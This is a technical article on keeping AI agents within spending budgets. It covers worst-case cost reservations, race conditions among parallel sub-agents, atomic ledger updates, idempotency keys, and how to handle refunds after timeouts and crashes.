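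Prices also change while agents are in use. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, new prices for two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, took effect on 30 July 2026. Three weeks later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a cut to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a promotion guaranteed only until 21 November. A program that keeps using old prices after a cut merely stops before spending its full budget, but after a rise it can exceed its limit. If Sol's output price went back to $30 and the program kept using $20, its ledger would show $10.00 for output that actually cost $15.00.

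Subscription allowances have the same weakness. The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026) reports that OpenAI mistakenly discounted usage in the models' launch week. After the correction, subscribers reached their limits 40 percent faster on Astra, though OpenAI did not charge them for the difference.

OpenAI's example program guards against stale prices by refusing to send real requests until somebody has checked the price list and entered the date. It also compares the model and processing tier named in each reply with the ones it priced. Prices can change after that date, so the operator has to keep checking them.

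### The price of caution

Over 5,190 calls, Khan's default estimator reserved 6.20 times the actual cost on average. The median was 2.51, because a minority of very large over-estimates raised the average. An adaptive version had a median of 2.11 and added no delay. Using the provider's token counter lowered the ratio to about 1.0 to 1.1, but each count took roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds, which adds 16 to 29 minutes over a run of 1,000 calls.

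Counting the input exactly removes only the input's share of the overestimate. The reservation for OpenAI's support ticket used an exact count and was still 1.46 times the actual cost, and the $10.00 agent reserves about three times what it spends. The ratio of reserved to actual cost is likely to be near 1.0 only when replies run close to their cap or contribute little to the bill.

Reserving too much makes a program refuse work it could have paid for. Khan added the reserving software to Rig, an agent framework, and gave it 40 tasks and a cap of $0.05. It completed 22 tasks for $0.0404, or about $0.0018 each. It refused the other 18 because the software was reserving about $0.0104 per task, 5.64 times the actual cost, and only $0.0096 was left. That would have paid for about five more tasks. The cap would still have stopped the run early, because Khan expected all 40 tasks to cost $0.073.

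When calls run one at a time, the program gets the unused part of each reservation back before the next call, so the money left at the end is always less than one reservation. This leftover matters more when the budget is small. If every call reserves $0.40 and costs $0.13, the $10.00 agent stops after 74 calls, having spent $9.62. With a limit of $1.00, it would stop after five calls, having spent $0.65. With a limit of $0.39, it would refuse the first call, even though three calls would have cost exactly $0.39. Similarly, in one of Khan's tests with the $0.0054 cap, the reserving version stayed within the cap in all 30 runs because it refused every call.

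A program can recover some of this money by lowering the output cap as the balance shrinks. With $0.38 left and $0.0975 set aside for input, the $10.00 agent can afford a cap of

($0.38 − $0.0975) / $15.00 × 1,000,000 ≈ 18,800 tokens

That is still far more than its usual reply of 2,200 tokens, so the call can go ahead. The method stops being useful when the cap is so low that the model is likely to run out of tokens before it answers.

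### Costs that are not tokens

The token formula covers only part of what an agent can spend. OpenAI's example leaves out hosted tools, storage, other processing tiers, and the separate prices for some regions and for very long inputs. An operator who uses any of these has to add a maximum cost for each to the estimate.

A hosted tool, such as web search, runs on the provider's side during a model request. OpenAI may charge a fee for each search as well as for tokens. The model also reads its input again after each search, with the new results added. The worst case can be calculated only if the number of searches is limited. Suppose the $10.00 agent allows five searches in a request, each returning up to 4,000 tokens, at a hypothetical fee of $0.01 per search. The model may read the original 26,000 tokens six times, which costs $0.585 at the cache-write price. Reading the accumulated results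 after each search adds up to $0.225, and the fees add $0.05. With $0.30 for output, the worst case rises from $0.40 to $1.16.

Cloud machines and storage cost money for as long as they exist. For a machine, the reservation is the hourly price multiplied by the longest time it can run. For example, if a machine costs $2.00 an hour and is shut down after 30 minutes, the reservation is $1.00. The shutdown has to work without the agent, because a crashed agent cannot switch anything off. Stored files often outlast the run that created them, so the program should set a deletion date and reserve the cost of storing them until then.

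Purchases are usually easier to estimate because the seller states the price in advance. The program should reserve the total, including tax and delivery. OpenAI's *Poznámky k vydaniu* (2026), the Slovak edition of its release notes, describes a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet that shows the user the merchant, the items and the total before the agent pays. The program can reserve the amount the user approves.

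Some actions have no known maximum cost, such as starting a subscription that renews until somebody cancels it or hiring a contractor who bills by the hour. If the program counts an unknown price as zero, as Docker's software does for some models, the budget won't limit the actions on which the agent could spend the most. The operator can sometimes set a maximum by using a fixed-price contract or a payment card with its own limit. Otherwise the program should refuse the action, because any amount it reserved would be a guess.

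## Reserving money when actions and sub-agents run in parallel

A worst-case estimate protects the budget only if nothing else spends the same money between the check and the charge. Agents often act in parallel, for example by fetching five web pages at once or starting three sub-agents that call the model independently. A pre-check that works for one call at a time can then approve all of these calls even if their combined cost exceeds the budget.

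### How two correct checks overspend

Suppose the $10.00 agent has reached S = $8.50 and has two workers, A and B, running at the same time. Each plans a $1.00 action. The program checks the balance before each action and records the cost afterwards, but it makes no reservations.

| Step | What happens | S in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A checks the balance: $8.50 + $1.00 is within $10.00 | $8.50 |
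| 2 | B makes the same check and gets the same answer | $8.50 |
| 3 | A and B both dispatch their requests | $8.50 |
| 4 | A's reply arrives and the program records $1.00 | $9.50 |
| 5 | B's reply arrives and the program records $1.00 | $10.50 |

Both checks were correct when they ran, but the agent still overspent by $0.50. Programmers call this fault a race condition because the result depends on timing. If B had checked after step 4, the program would have refused B's action.

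The overshoot grows with the number of workers. If n workers check together and each then spends c, the overshoot is S + nc − L. Ten workers in the same position would spend $10.00 on top of the $8.50 already spent, exceeding the limit by $8.50. Mavashev's *Your AI Agent Budget Check Has a Race Condition* gives a similar example, in which ten workers all see the same $5 and all proceed. Mavashev blames the design, since all ten reads are correct. Such code passes a demonstration and light testing because it fails only when workers overlap.

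Budget checks by parallel workers overlap easily when the workers make model calls, because a call takes seconds or minutes and the ledger shows the old balance the whole time. This can happen even on a single processor. Python's asyncio library, which many agents use, runs one task at a time but switches to another whenever a task waits for a reply, so every worker can finish its check before the first call returns.

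A related fault can corrupt the ledger. Suppose each worker reads the total, adds its own cost and writes the result back. If A and B both read $8.50 and each adds $1.00, both write $9.50. The customer has spent $10.50, but the ledger shows $9.50, so the program will admit another action of $0.50.

### The atomic reservation

The cure is to check the balance and set the money aside in one atomic step, meaning a step that no other worker can interrupt or observe half-finished:

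```
reserve(c):
    atomically:
        if S + R + c > L:
            return refused
        R = R + c
        return admitted
```

Worker A asks for $1.00. The sum is $8.50 + $0 + $1.00 = $9.50, so the program admits the action and R becomes $1.00. When B asks for $1.00, the sum is $8.50 + $1.00 + $1.00 = $10.50, and the program refuses. The two requests can arrive any distance apart in time, because the program must handle one of them first.

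B may be refused only temporarily. If A's action costs only $0.40, the ledger moves to S = $8.90 and R = $0, and B's $1.00 now fits. A program can therefore make B wait for outstanding reservations to clear before giving up, but waiting is pointless if B's action would not fit even with R at zero.

The rule keeps S + R within L as long as no action costs more than it reserved. The ledger starts with S + R = 0, and only three operations change the sum:

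- Reserving c raises the sum by c, and the program does this only if the result is at most L.
- Committing an action that reserved c and cost a takes c out of R and adds a to S. The sum changes by a − c, which is never positive when a ≤ c.
- Refunding an unused reservation lowers the sum by c.

Because each operation is atomic, the operations take effect one at a time, however many workers there are. None of them can push S + R above L. As long as no action costs more than it reserved, the customer never owes more than S + R, so the real bill also stays within L, even while the ledger is behind. If some actions cost more than they reserved, the bill can exceed L by at most the total of those excesses.

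*budget* (2026), a Go package for an agent runtime, checks the limit and reserves the money in one atomic step. According to its documentation, the test leaves out c and admits an action as long as spending plus reservations has not yet reached the limit. In the running example, A passes at $8.50 and B passes at $9.50, so the two can again spend $10.50. A third worker would fail, so the overshoot stays below one estimate no matter how many workers there are. That is a large improvement on having no reservations, but the documentation's claim that the limit holds whenever the estimates are upper bounds does not follow from this test.

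### Cards, warehouses and prepaid phones

Other industries settled on the same rule long before agents existed, and the most familiar case is a card payment. *Place a hold on a payment method*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, describes a hotel that authorises the full price before a guest arrives and captures the money at check-out. A seller can capture less than the authorised amount, for instance $7.50 of $10.99, and the other $3.49 goes back to the customer automatically. An online card authorisation usually lapses after seven days, which is safe for the cardholder because the seller loses the right to collect. An agent's reservation can't safely lapse on a timer, because a model provider can still bill for a request after the local program has stopped tracking it.

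Database researchers needed the rule for long-running transactions. The usual method was to lock a record until a transaction ended, which blocked everybody else. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) proposed setting aside a quantity instead and testing each new request against the worst combination of outcomes for all open transactions. In the paper's worked example, stock on hand is 100. One transaction sets aside 50, so the final stock will be 50 if it goes through and 100 if it doesn't. Another asks to take 50 and leave at least 20. That request fails because the lowest possible result would be 0. A request to take 20 and leave at least 30 succeeds. A return of 30 items that is not yet final raises the highest possible stock but not the lowest, so nobody can promise those items to a customer yet.

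In a spend budget, the lowest possible balance is L − S − R. A new reservation c must leave that balance at or above zero, which is the condition S + R + c ≤ L. O'Neil contrasts escrow with an earlier database method that tested a quantity when the program requested it and again at the end, cancelling the transaction if the second test failed. An agent can't use that method because the provider has already charged for the call by the time of the second test.

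Telephone companies apply the rule to prepaid customers. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz, 2019), the internet standard RFC 8506, defines credit control as checking for credit, reserving it, deducting what the customer used and refunding the rest. A central server reserves money and grants the network equipment a quota of, say, minutes or megabytes. The equipment meters the service, reports what the customer used and requests another quota. If the price is about to rise, the server sizes the quota as though the customer will use all of it at the higher price.

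A phone network can reserve money in small amounts because it measures use as it happens and can cut the customer off. The cost of an agent's model call is known only when the reply arrives, so the agent has to reserve the most the call could cost before making it. When several calls run at the same time, the total reserved can be several times what they will cost.

### One process or many machines

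Within a single process, a lock makes the reservation atomic. A worker takes the lock, compares the sum with the limit, raises R and releases the lock. Other workers can't reserve until the lock is released. The worker should release it before dispatching the request. Holding it until the reply arrives would also prevent the overspend, but the workers would then run one at a time.

A lock of this kind exists in the memory of one process and does nothing for another. Microsoft's two test processes, which could together spend $4 against a $2 limit, would have done so with a perfect lock in each. Separate processes and machines need one shared ledger, and the simplest is a row in a database that the program changes with a single conditional statement:

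```
UPDATE ledger
SET reserved = reserved + 1.00
WHERE run_id = 'run-42'
  AND spent + reserved + 1.00 <= spend_limit;
```

The database reports how many rows it changed. If it changed one row, the reservation succeeded. If it changed none, the program must refuse the action. Splitting the update into a read and a later write can bring the race back, even inside a database transaction, because the default settings of several common databases let two transactions both read the old balance before either writes. To prevent this, the program has to lock the row when it reads it, or have the database run the transactions as if one followed the other.

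Compare-and-set, which is common in stores that don't offer full transactions, replaces a record only if it has not changed since the program read it. Suppose A and B both read version 7 of the ledger, with S = $8.50 and R = $0. A writes R = $1.00 on condition that the record is still at version 7, and the store accepts it as version 8. B attempts the same write, which fails, so B reads the record again, finds $9.50 already committed or reserved, and has to refuse its action. The Go package stores a record for each run and updates it this way, so a run that restarts after a crash picks up its earlier spending. When many workers compete for one record, most of their writes fail and they have to retry, but the delay is milliseconds, which is short compared with a model call.

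The ledger should also store money as whole numbers of a small unit. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic can't represent $0.10 exactly, and the rounding errors from thousands of small additions can make a check against the limit give the wrong result. Khan's software counts in units of $0.00001.

The program must check a shared ledger before every paid action and fail closed, refusing the action, if it can't reach the ledger. With a lease, the central ledger reserves a larger sum, perhaps $1.00, for one machine, which then approves its own small actions against that sum without contacting the ledger each time. The machine can keep working through a short outage, but it holds money that other machines might need. Khan sketches such a service for agents but has not built or tested it, and says the hard part is reconciling the accounts when the connection fails while a machine is reporting its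 spending.

### Idempotency keys

Networks lose replies as well as requests. Suppose worker A requests a $1.00 reservation from the shared ledger when S = $8.50. The ledger raises R to $1.00, but the confirmation never arrives, so A sends the request again. The ledger now computes $8.50 + $1.00 + $1.00 = $10.50 and rejects the request, because A's first reservation still counts against the limit. With more money left, the ledger would have accepted the repeat and reserved $2.00 for an action that needs $1.00.

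An idempotency key prevents both outcomes. The program attaches a unique label to the request, and the ledger stores the label in the same atomic step that raises R. When a request arrives with a label it has already stored, the ledger returns the existing reservation and leaves R alone. The pseudocode needs one more test inside the atomic block, before the comparison with L:

```
if key is already stored:
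    return the stored reservation and its state
```

The label has to stay the same across retries and differ between actions. Mavashev uses the identifier of the step in the run, which meets both conditions. If the program generates a new label for each attempt, the label offers no protection against repeats. If a request arrives with a known label but a different amount, the ledger should return an error, since the caller has probably reused the label for another action.

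The ledger also has to return the reservation's state, because a repeated request may arrive late. In Mavashev's sample code, the program releases the reservation when a call fails. If the framework then retries the step under the same key, the ledger finds a reservation that no longer holds money, which the program must not treat as permission to spend.

Retrying a paid request requires a new reservation under a new key, unless the outside service recognises repeated requests. If a model call times out and the program sends it again under the same $1.00 reservation, the provider may bill for both calls, but the reservation covers only one. Many payment services do recognise repeated requests, so a program can retry a purchase without buying the item twice if it sends the service the same key each time.

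Several layers of software, such as the agent framework, a gateway and the ledger, may try to recognise repeats. Bertz and colleagues advise that only one part of a charging system should do this, to avoid debiting or crediting an account more than once for the same event. For a spend budget, the ledger is the natural place because it can store the key and change the balance together.

### The forgetful-operator experiment

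Khan tested the race with real model calls in the "forgetful-operator" experiment, named after a programmer who forgets the lock. In each trial, a parent agent started three children at the same time, and each child tried to make one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. The programs estimated each call at 31 units of $0.00001, but a call with the main prompt cost 23. Khan ran five versions 30 times each. Four of them had a cap of 60 units, or $0.0006, which is enough for two calls but not for three, which cost 69 units.

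| Version | Cap (units) | Trials over the cap | Calls admitted per trial | Mean spend (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Python, shared counter, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| B: Python, shared counter, lock and reservation | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| C: Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| D: Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
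| E: Rust, shared budget, lock and reservation | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 | 1 |

In version A, each child checked the balance before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so all three calls went ahead and the total exceeded the cap by 15 percent. In version B, the program reserved 31 units for the child that reached the lock first. It refused the other two because a second reservation would have brought the total to 62, which was over the cap. If one of them had waited until the first call settled at 23 units, it could have gone ahead, because its reservation would have brought the total to only 54.

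Version C gave each child 20 units, less than the 31 it needed, and refused every call. Version D raised the cap to 100, which gave each child 33 units and let all three finish.

The comparison between rows A and B matters most, because only B did useful work under a cap that A broke on the same prompt. C spent nothing, and D's cap was high enough that even the unlocked version would have stayed within it. Khan ran E with a much shorter prompt, so each call used only one unit, and three calls could not have broken the cap of 60 even without a lock. The evidence that E's lock worked is that it admitted only one of the three children.

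That comparison is convincing because the cause is clear. As in Khan's test of six set-ups, the 30 trials of each version were nearly identical, so they demonstrate a mechanism. The unlocked program is also a small reconstruction that Khan wrote for the test. It is linked to practice by the 11 catalogue entries in which sub-agents' combined spending got past a limit.

Khan also tested caps of 50, 60, 69 and 100 units. The unlocked version overspent exactly when the three calls together cost more than the cap, which happened at 50 and 60 but not at 69 or 100. A team that tests its budget code with a generous limit will therefore miss this bug.

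### What Rust's ownership types add

Versions C and D use the ownership rules of the Rust programming language, which let the compiler catch some of these mistakes before the program runs. Every value in Rust has one owner. Passing a value to another part of the program moves it, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old name. Rust copies simple values such as numbers instead of moving them, but a programmer can define a type that can't be copied.

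Khan's budget is such a type. Spending from it uses up the old budget and returns a new one with the remainder and a receipt for the reservation. Splitting it uses up the parent and returns two budgets that add up to the original amount. Merging does the reverse. Two parts of the program can never hold the same money.

Khan showed the effect with three Rust translations of the unlocked Python program. One gave the same budget to two children, another tried to copy it, and the last kept using the parent's budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three. In Python, the corresponding mistake runs without error until the workers overlap.

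With Rust's types, programmers don't have to remember the rule at every place where sub-agents share money. The types don't make the spending limit any tighter than a correctly written counter does. Versions B and E stayed within the cap with ordinary locks. The estimate can still be wrong, and the comparison with the limit still happens at run time.

Rust does not reject every program with this kind of race. A developer could keep the balance as a plain number behind a lock, then take the lock once to check the balance and again later to record the cost. That program compiles, and it overspends just as version A does. Khan's type protects the budget only if all paid calls use it, and code that can create a new budget or call the provider directly can bypass it. Khan allows only approved parts of the program to create budgets, but notes that third-party libraries using Rust's unchecked features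 could still forge one.

Single-owner budgets are also less flexible, because they prevent agents from drawing on the same sum even when they have good reason to. Khan's software offers a separate shared pool for such cases, which uses a lock. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust, and the Python version of the software can check for misuse only while the program runs. For most existing agents, the practical approach is to put the atomic reservation in one well-tested function and route every paid call through it.

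### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An agent that delegates work can let its sub-agents share one budget or give each a separate allowance. Suppose an agent with a $10.00 budget has spent $4.00 and starts three sub-agents with the remaining $6.00. If they share the budget, every call reserves money from the $6.00 through the same atomic operation, and any sub-agent can use what is left. If the agent divides the money equally, each sub-agent can spend only its own $2.00, even when the others have money left over.

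A shared pot leaves less money unused than equal allowances do. Suppose one sub-agent finishes after spending $0.50 and another needs $3.00. A shared pot can cover both, but with equal allowances of $2.00, the second sub-agent runs out while $1.50 of the first's allowance sits idle. The difference is largest when money is short. If $1.00 is left and each call reserves $0.40, a shared pot can cover two calls at once, but three equal allowances of $0.33 are each too small for even one. Versions B and C of Khan's experiment show the same effect. Under the same cap, the shared counter admitted one call and the split budget admitted none. Bertz and colleagues call this problem credit fragmentation and avoid it by letting several services draw on a common pool.

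When sub-agents share a budget, one of them can use it all. Khan ran four sub-agents at once in the Rig framework with a shared budget of $0.05. They spent $0.0400 in total, which was within the cap, but the budget was first come, first served, and they completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. If the busiest had been stuck in a retry loop, it could have used the money the others needed to finish.

A design can combine the two by keeping a shared pot and adding a ceiling for each sub-agent. If three sub-agents share a $6.00 pot and each has a $3.00 ceiling, the ceilings can safely add up to $9.00, because they set no money aside and every action still has to fit within the pot. Docker's software supports this by letting an agent name several budgets, all of which apply, although it checks them only between turns. In a reserving system, the program has to check the pot and the ceiling and update both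 reserved totals in one atomic step. Otherwise, an action could reserve money from the pot and then fail the ceiling check, leaving that money reserved for an action that was refused.

When a parent agent gives its sub-agents separate allowances, these must total no more than the parent's remaining balance. Ye and Tan require the budgets that a parent hands out to sum to no more than its own, which could be read as its original limit. Under that reading, an agent with a $10.00 limit that has already spent $4.00 could give three sub-agents $3.33 each, and total spending could reach $13.99.

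The ledger can enforce this if the parent treats each allowance as a reservation. Handing out three allowances of $2.00 raises the parent's R to $6.00, and each sub-agent gets its own ledger with L = $2.00. By the earlier proof, a sub-agent that reserves before each action can't spend more than $2.00. The parent can therefore treat the sub-agent as an action that never costs more than its reservation, so the proof holds for the parent too. The same argument covers sub-agents that start further sub-agents, to any depth.

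Ye and Tan describe three ways to set the sub-agents' budgets. The parent can divide the money equally, divide it in proportion to each task's estimated difficulty, or let sub-agents request what they need, with a cap on each request. They suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent for coordination and surprises. Holding back 10 percent of $6.00 leaves $5.40, so three tasks weighted 3, 2 and 1 would get $2.70, $1.80 and $0.90.

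As each sub-agent finishes, its unused money returns to a pool:

available pool = amount held back + sum over finished sub-agents of (allowance − actual spending)

If the sub-agent with $2.70 finishes after spending $1.20, it returns $1.50, and the pool grows from $0.60 to $2.10. The parent can then top up a sub-agent that is running short, which recovers much of the flexibility of a shared pot. The money must not return until all of the sub-agent's requests and helpers have finished. Some may still be running after it reports its result, and they could spend money that the parent has already given to another sub-agent. Bertz and colleagues apply a similar rule to phone charging, where every sub-session has to close and report its use before the main session can close.

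Ye and Tan tested their allocation rule on a pipeline of three agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. The pipeline had a budget of 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. Across 50 topics in technology, science, business, health and society, the software never allocated more than the total budget. In one run, however, an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

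In the run that Ye and Tan present as evidence that enforcement works, the monitor stopped the agent only after the agent had gone 40 percent over its allowance. Their paper defines the conservation law as a limit on what the agents consume, but the trial's count of zero violations refers to what the software allocated. The software can keep allocations within a total by simple arithmetic when it delegates work, but this limits the bill only if every agent stays within its share. A monitor that adds up tokens after each action can't ensure that. The agents in the pipeline also worked one after another, so the trial did not test simultaneous spending.

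The contracts also made report quality more consistent, with 26.7 times less variance than in runs without them. Most of that difference came from one disastrous run without contracts. Excluding that run, the variance was 1.4 times lower with contracts.

Agent Contracts can stay within a spending cap when a program checks each call in advance. Khan compared this setup with a locked Python counter and the Rust software under a cap of $0.02, and all three admitted one call, refused the next and stayed within the cap. Khan adds that the program has to make this check everywhere it calls a model.

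## Committing the real cost and refunding the rest

A reservation should stay in the ledger until the program has determined what the action cost or confirmed that it never dispatched the action. Sometimes the program can do neither, and designs differ widely in how they handle that case.

Suppose the agent with the $10.00 budget has spent S = $8.50 and reserves R = $1.00 for an action, which leaves $0.50 for other workers. The action costs $0.60, so the program commits $0.60 and refunds $0.40. Now S = $9.10, R = $0 and $0.90 is available. If the call times out instead and the program charges the full $1.00, only $0.50 is available. The table starts from the same position.

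| How the action ends | What the ledger should do | Available afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refused before dispatch | Reserve nothing, or refund $1.00 if a later check refuses the action | $1.50 |
| Cancelled before dispatch | Refund $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Finished at a known cost of $0.60 | Commit $0.60 and refund $0.40 | $0.90 |
| Failed after dispatch, with a reported cost of $0.20 | Commit $0.20 and refund $0.80 | $1.30 |
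| Failed after dispatch, with no reported cost | Keep $1.00 reserved | $0.50 |
| Timed out | Keep $1.00 reserved | $0.50 |
| Stream cut off before the usage figure arrived | Keep $1.00 reserved until the program can look up the cost | $0.50 |
| Finished at $1.20, above the reservation | Commit $1.20, refund nothing and block the run | $0.30, but blocked |

The commit and the refund have to reach the ledger in one atomic write. If the program removes the $1.00 reservation before adding the $0.60 cost, the ledger briefly shows $1.50 available. Another worker could reserve all of it, and adding the $0.60 would then take the total to $10.60. If the program adds the cost first, S + R is briefly $10.10, and the ledger rejects even a one-cent action. The Go package *budget* avoids both problems by releasing the estimate and charging the actual cost in a single write.

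Returning the whole reservation after a successful call is another mistake. An add-on in rig-compose, a Rust library that accompanies the Rig framework, reserves a fixed amount before each tool call and returns all of it when the tool finishes. This limits how much work runs at once, not how much the agent spends. With a budget of $10.00 and $1.00 reserved per call, it would allow any number of calls as long as no more than ten overlapped. The library's separate token budget does record usage, so that is the part to use for limiting spending.

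### Calls that fail after dispatch

A failed call can still cost money. Ethereum, a blockchain network that runs programs for a fee, has an explicit rule for this. The sender of a transaction supplies a maximum amount of gas, the unit in which the network measures computation, and each operation uses some of it. ethos.dev's *Ethereum Gas, Fuel & Fees* gives the fee as

fee = (starting gas − remaining gas) × gas price

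If the sender supplies 100,000 gas at 0.00000002 ether per unit and the program uses 60,000, the sender pays 0.0012 ether and gets the other 0.0008 back. If the program runs out of gas, the network undoes the program's changes but still collects the full 0.002 ether. MetaMask's *Why did I pay gas fees for a failed transaction?* says this is because the network has to do the computation whether or not the transaction succeeds.

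An Ethereum program can also stop early with a revert instruction. The sender then pays for the gas used so far and gets the rest back. *EVM on WASM*, a change to software that runs Ethereum programs, added this refund for top-level calls.

Ethereum meters every operation, so the amount used is always known, but a failed model call may return an error with no usage figure. If the error includes usage, the ledger can refund the unused part of the reservation, as Ethereum does for a reverted transaction. Otherwise, the safe course is to keep the full reservation, as Ethereum keeps the full gas fee when a transaction runs out of gas.

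The program must therefore distinguish a missing cost from a cost of zero. The *budget* package refunds the whole reservation when an action reports zero usage, and its settlement function ignores any accompanying error, so a failed call with an empty usage report could get a full refund. OpenAI's controller instead raises an error, labeled an uncertain charge, when usage figures are missing or don't add up.

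Even a reported figure may be provisional. In *The requests with model provider errors are still included in usage* (2026), a forum thread about the code editor Cursor, a reply explains that failed requests can show up as usage at first. The system usually marks them "Errored, no Charge" later. A program that keeps the reservation until then doesn't have to reverse a commit.

### Timeouts and interrupted streams

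After a timeout, the program stops waiting, but the model may keep running. OpenAI therefore keeps the reservation in place when a request times out. A program could also move the $1.00 from R to S, which leaves the same $0.50 available. Keeping it in R is better if the program may still learn the real cost, because it can then commit $0.60 and refund $0.40 as usual.

To find the real cost, the program needs a record of the individual call. OpenAI's cost reports show daily totals, which don't separate one call's cost from the others. For a purchase, the program may be able to get the original result by retrying with the same idempotency key.

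Many programs stream a model's reply, receiving it in pieces as the model writes. Whether closing the connection early stops the charges depends on the provider. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek among the providers that stop both the model and the billing when a stream is closed. With Google, Mistral, AWS Bedrock and others, the model keeps writing and the customer pays for the complete reply. The same is true of any request that isn't streamed.

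Whether cancelling a reply stops the billing can make a large difference to the cost. Suppose the agent with the $10.00 budget cancels a reply after 1,000 output tokens, with its usual cap of 20,000 and a price of $15.00 per million. The output costs about $0.015 if cancelling stops the billing and up to $0.30 if it doesn't.

If cancelling a stream loses the final usage figure, the Rust library minillmlib can look up the cost in OpenRouter's record of the call. If the program cancels through the library's function, the library waits for the lookup to finish. If the program drops the stream instead, a background task does the lookup, and the result can be lost if the program shuts down first.

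Streams can also hide errors. Once a provider starts responding, the HTTP status code is fixed at 200 ("OK"), and any later error arrives inside the stream. A program that checks only the status code could treat a failed call as a success that used nothing.

### When the cost exceeds the reservation

If the action costs $1.20, the ledger should record $1.20 even if that takes S above L. The limit is there to block new actions, and leaving a past action out of the ledger doesn't cancel its charge.

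Cycles, a protocol and server for agent budgets, offers three policies for this case. The default, REJECT, refuses the commit. Cycles acknowledges that this leaves a gap in the accounts if the work has already happened, and recommends adding 10 to 20 percent to estimates. The gap can be much larger than the $0.20 excess. If the program doesn't send an acceptable commit in time, the reservation expires, the server returns the whole $1.00, and the ledger shows $1.50 available when only $0.30 is left.

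The policy ALLOW_IF_AVAILABLE accepts the commit if the remaining balance covers the excess, and otherwise rejects it with the same result. ALLOW_WITH_OVERDRAFT records the excess as debt, up to a limit the operator sets. An agent budget should use this policy with a generous overdraft limit, because a tight one would only stop the ledger from recording real charges. The generous limit doesn't let the agent spend more, since Cycles blocks new reservations while any debt is outstanding.

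When a call costs more than its reservation, OpenAI's controller records the higher cost and permanently blocks the run. This is sensible because one overrun shows that the estimates are not true upper bounds. But if a reply's reported token count exceeds the controller's per-request limits, the code raises an error before it records the cost. The ledger then holds only the original reservation, which could be far below the real cost of a call like those in the GPT-5.6 complaints. The block still prevents further spending in that run, but adding up the ledgers of many runs will give too low a total.

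### A worker that dies just after dispatch

The sharpest disagreement is over reservations that are never closed. Suppose a worker reserves $1.00 at S = $8.50, sends its request and fails before the reply arrives. The provider completes the call and charges $0.60. The customer has actually spent $9.10 and has $0.90 left, but no worker remains to commit the cost.

In rig-compose, the worker holds a handle, a value that represents its reserved tokens. If the worker's task fails or another part of the program cancels it, Rust discards the handle and the library refunds the full estimate. This prevents errors from permanently locking up the budget. The library's description of its token budget as a soft cap is accurate given this rule.

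Cycles gives each reservation a lifetime, 60 seconds by default, followed by a five-second grace period for late commits. A working client extends the lifetime by sending regular heartbeat messages. When the heartbeats stop, the reservation expires and the server refunds all of it, without checking whether any usage has occurred. Cycles also has an explicit release, which its lifecycle guide prescribes for work that stops "before any usage occurs". The Rust client may trigger a refund sooner, because it attempts a release as soon as the program drops an unfinished reservation.

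Khan's software takes the opposite approach. A successful call uses its receipt to claim a refund, and a failed call forfeits the receipt, so the $1.00 counts as spent. OpenAI's controller keeps the $1.00 reserved and permanently blocks the run. The quota service documented in elloloop's *Reservations* lets the operator choose what happens when a reservation expires. The setting REFUND_FULL returns the money, and CHARGE_FULL keeps it.

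| Design | What happens to the $1.00 | Ledger shows available | Error against the true $0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rig-compose | Full refund when the handle is dropped | $1.50 | $0.60 too high |
| Cycles | Full refund on expiry | $1.50 | $0.60 too high |
| Khan | Forfeited | $0.50 | $0.40 too low |
| OpenAI | Kept reserved, and the run blocked | $0.50, none of it usable | $0.40 too low |
| elloloop, REFUND_FULL | Full refund on expiry | $1.50 | $0.60 too high |
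| elloloop, CHARGE_FULL | Charged in full | $0.50 | $0.40 too low |

The comparison assumes that the ledger remains after the worker stops. Khan's software, OpenAI's controller and rig-compose all keep the balance in memory, so restarting the whole process resets the budget unless the operator saves a copy, just as a restart resets Docker's counters.

### Why a full refund requires certainty

Let c be the reservation and a the unknown actual cost, which lies between 0 and c. If the ledger refunds x, it still counts c − x against the limit. That covers the charge only if

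c − x ≥ a

Since a could be as large as c, the only refund that is safe in every case is x = 0. A full refund is safe only if a is certain to be zero, which for an abandoned request means the program is certain it never sent the request. If the provider later confirms that it charged nothing, the program can commit $0.00 as usual.

A wrong refund can repeat, so the error can grow well beyond $0.60. Suppose a corrupted record makes every worker crash just after dispatch, and a supervising program keeps starting new ones. If the ledger refunds each abandoned reservation in full, it returns to S = $8.50 every time. After 100 attempts, the agent has spent another $60.00 and the ledger still shows $1.50 available. Expiry slows this loop to about one attempt a minute at Cycles' default settings but doesn't stop it. If the ledger keeps the first $1.00 instead of refunding it, only $0.50 remains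 available and the ledger refuses the second attempt.

The program has to mark each reservation as dispatched just before sending the request. After a crash, it can refund any unmarked reservation, because that request was never sent. It must keep a marked one, even though the worker may have crashed just before sending. If the program made the mark after sending, a crash in between would make a sent request look unsent.

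A timer is safe for unmarked reservations only if a slow worker can't send its request after the reservation has expired. The ledger should therefore change the reservation from "reserved" to "dispatched" atomically, and reject the change if the reservation has already expired. The worker sends the request only if the change succeeds.

### Money locked up by dead workers

Under this rule, dead workers tie up money the agent may never have spent. Cycles calls this phantom consumption and treats it as a main reason for releasing reservations. If each worker reserved $0.40, 25 dead workers would lock the entire $10.00 budget, even if their calls cost only $3.25 in total.

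With occasional crashes the price is modest. If calls reserve $0.40 and cost $0.13, and one call in twenty loses its worker after dispatch, the average amount counted against the budget is

0.95 × $0.13 + 0.05 × $0.40 = $0.1435

The budget then covers about 9 percent fewer calls. If crashes are common enough to use up much more than that, the run should probably stop anyway.

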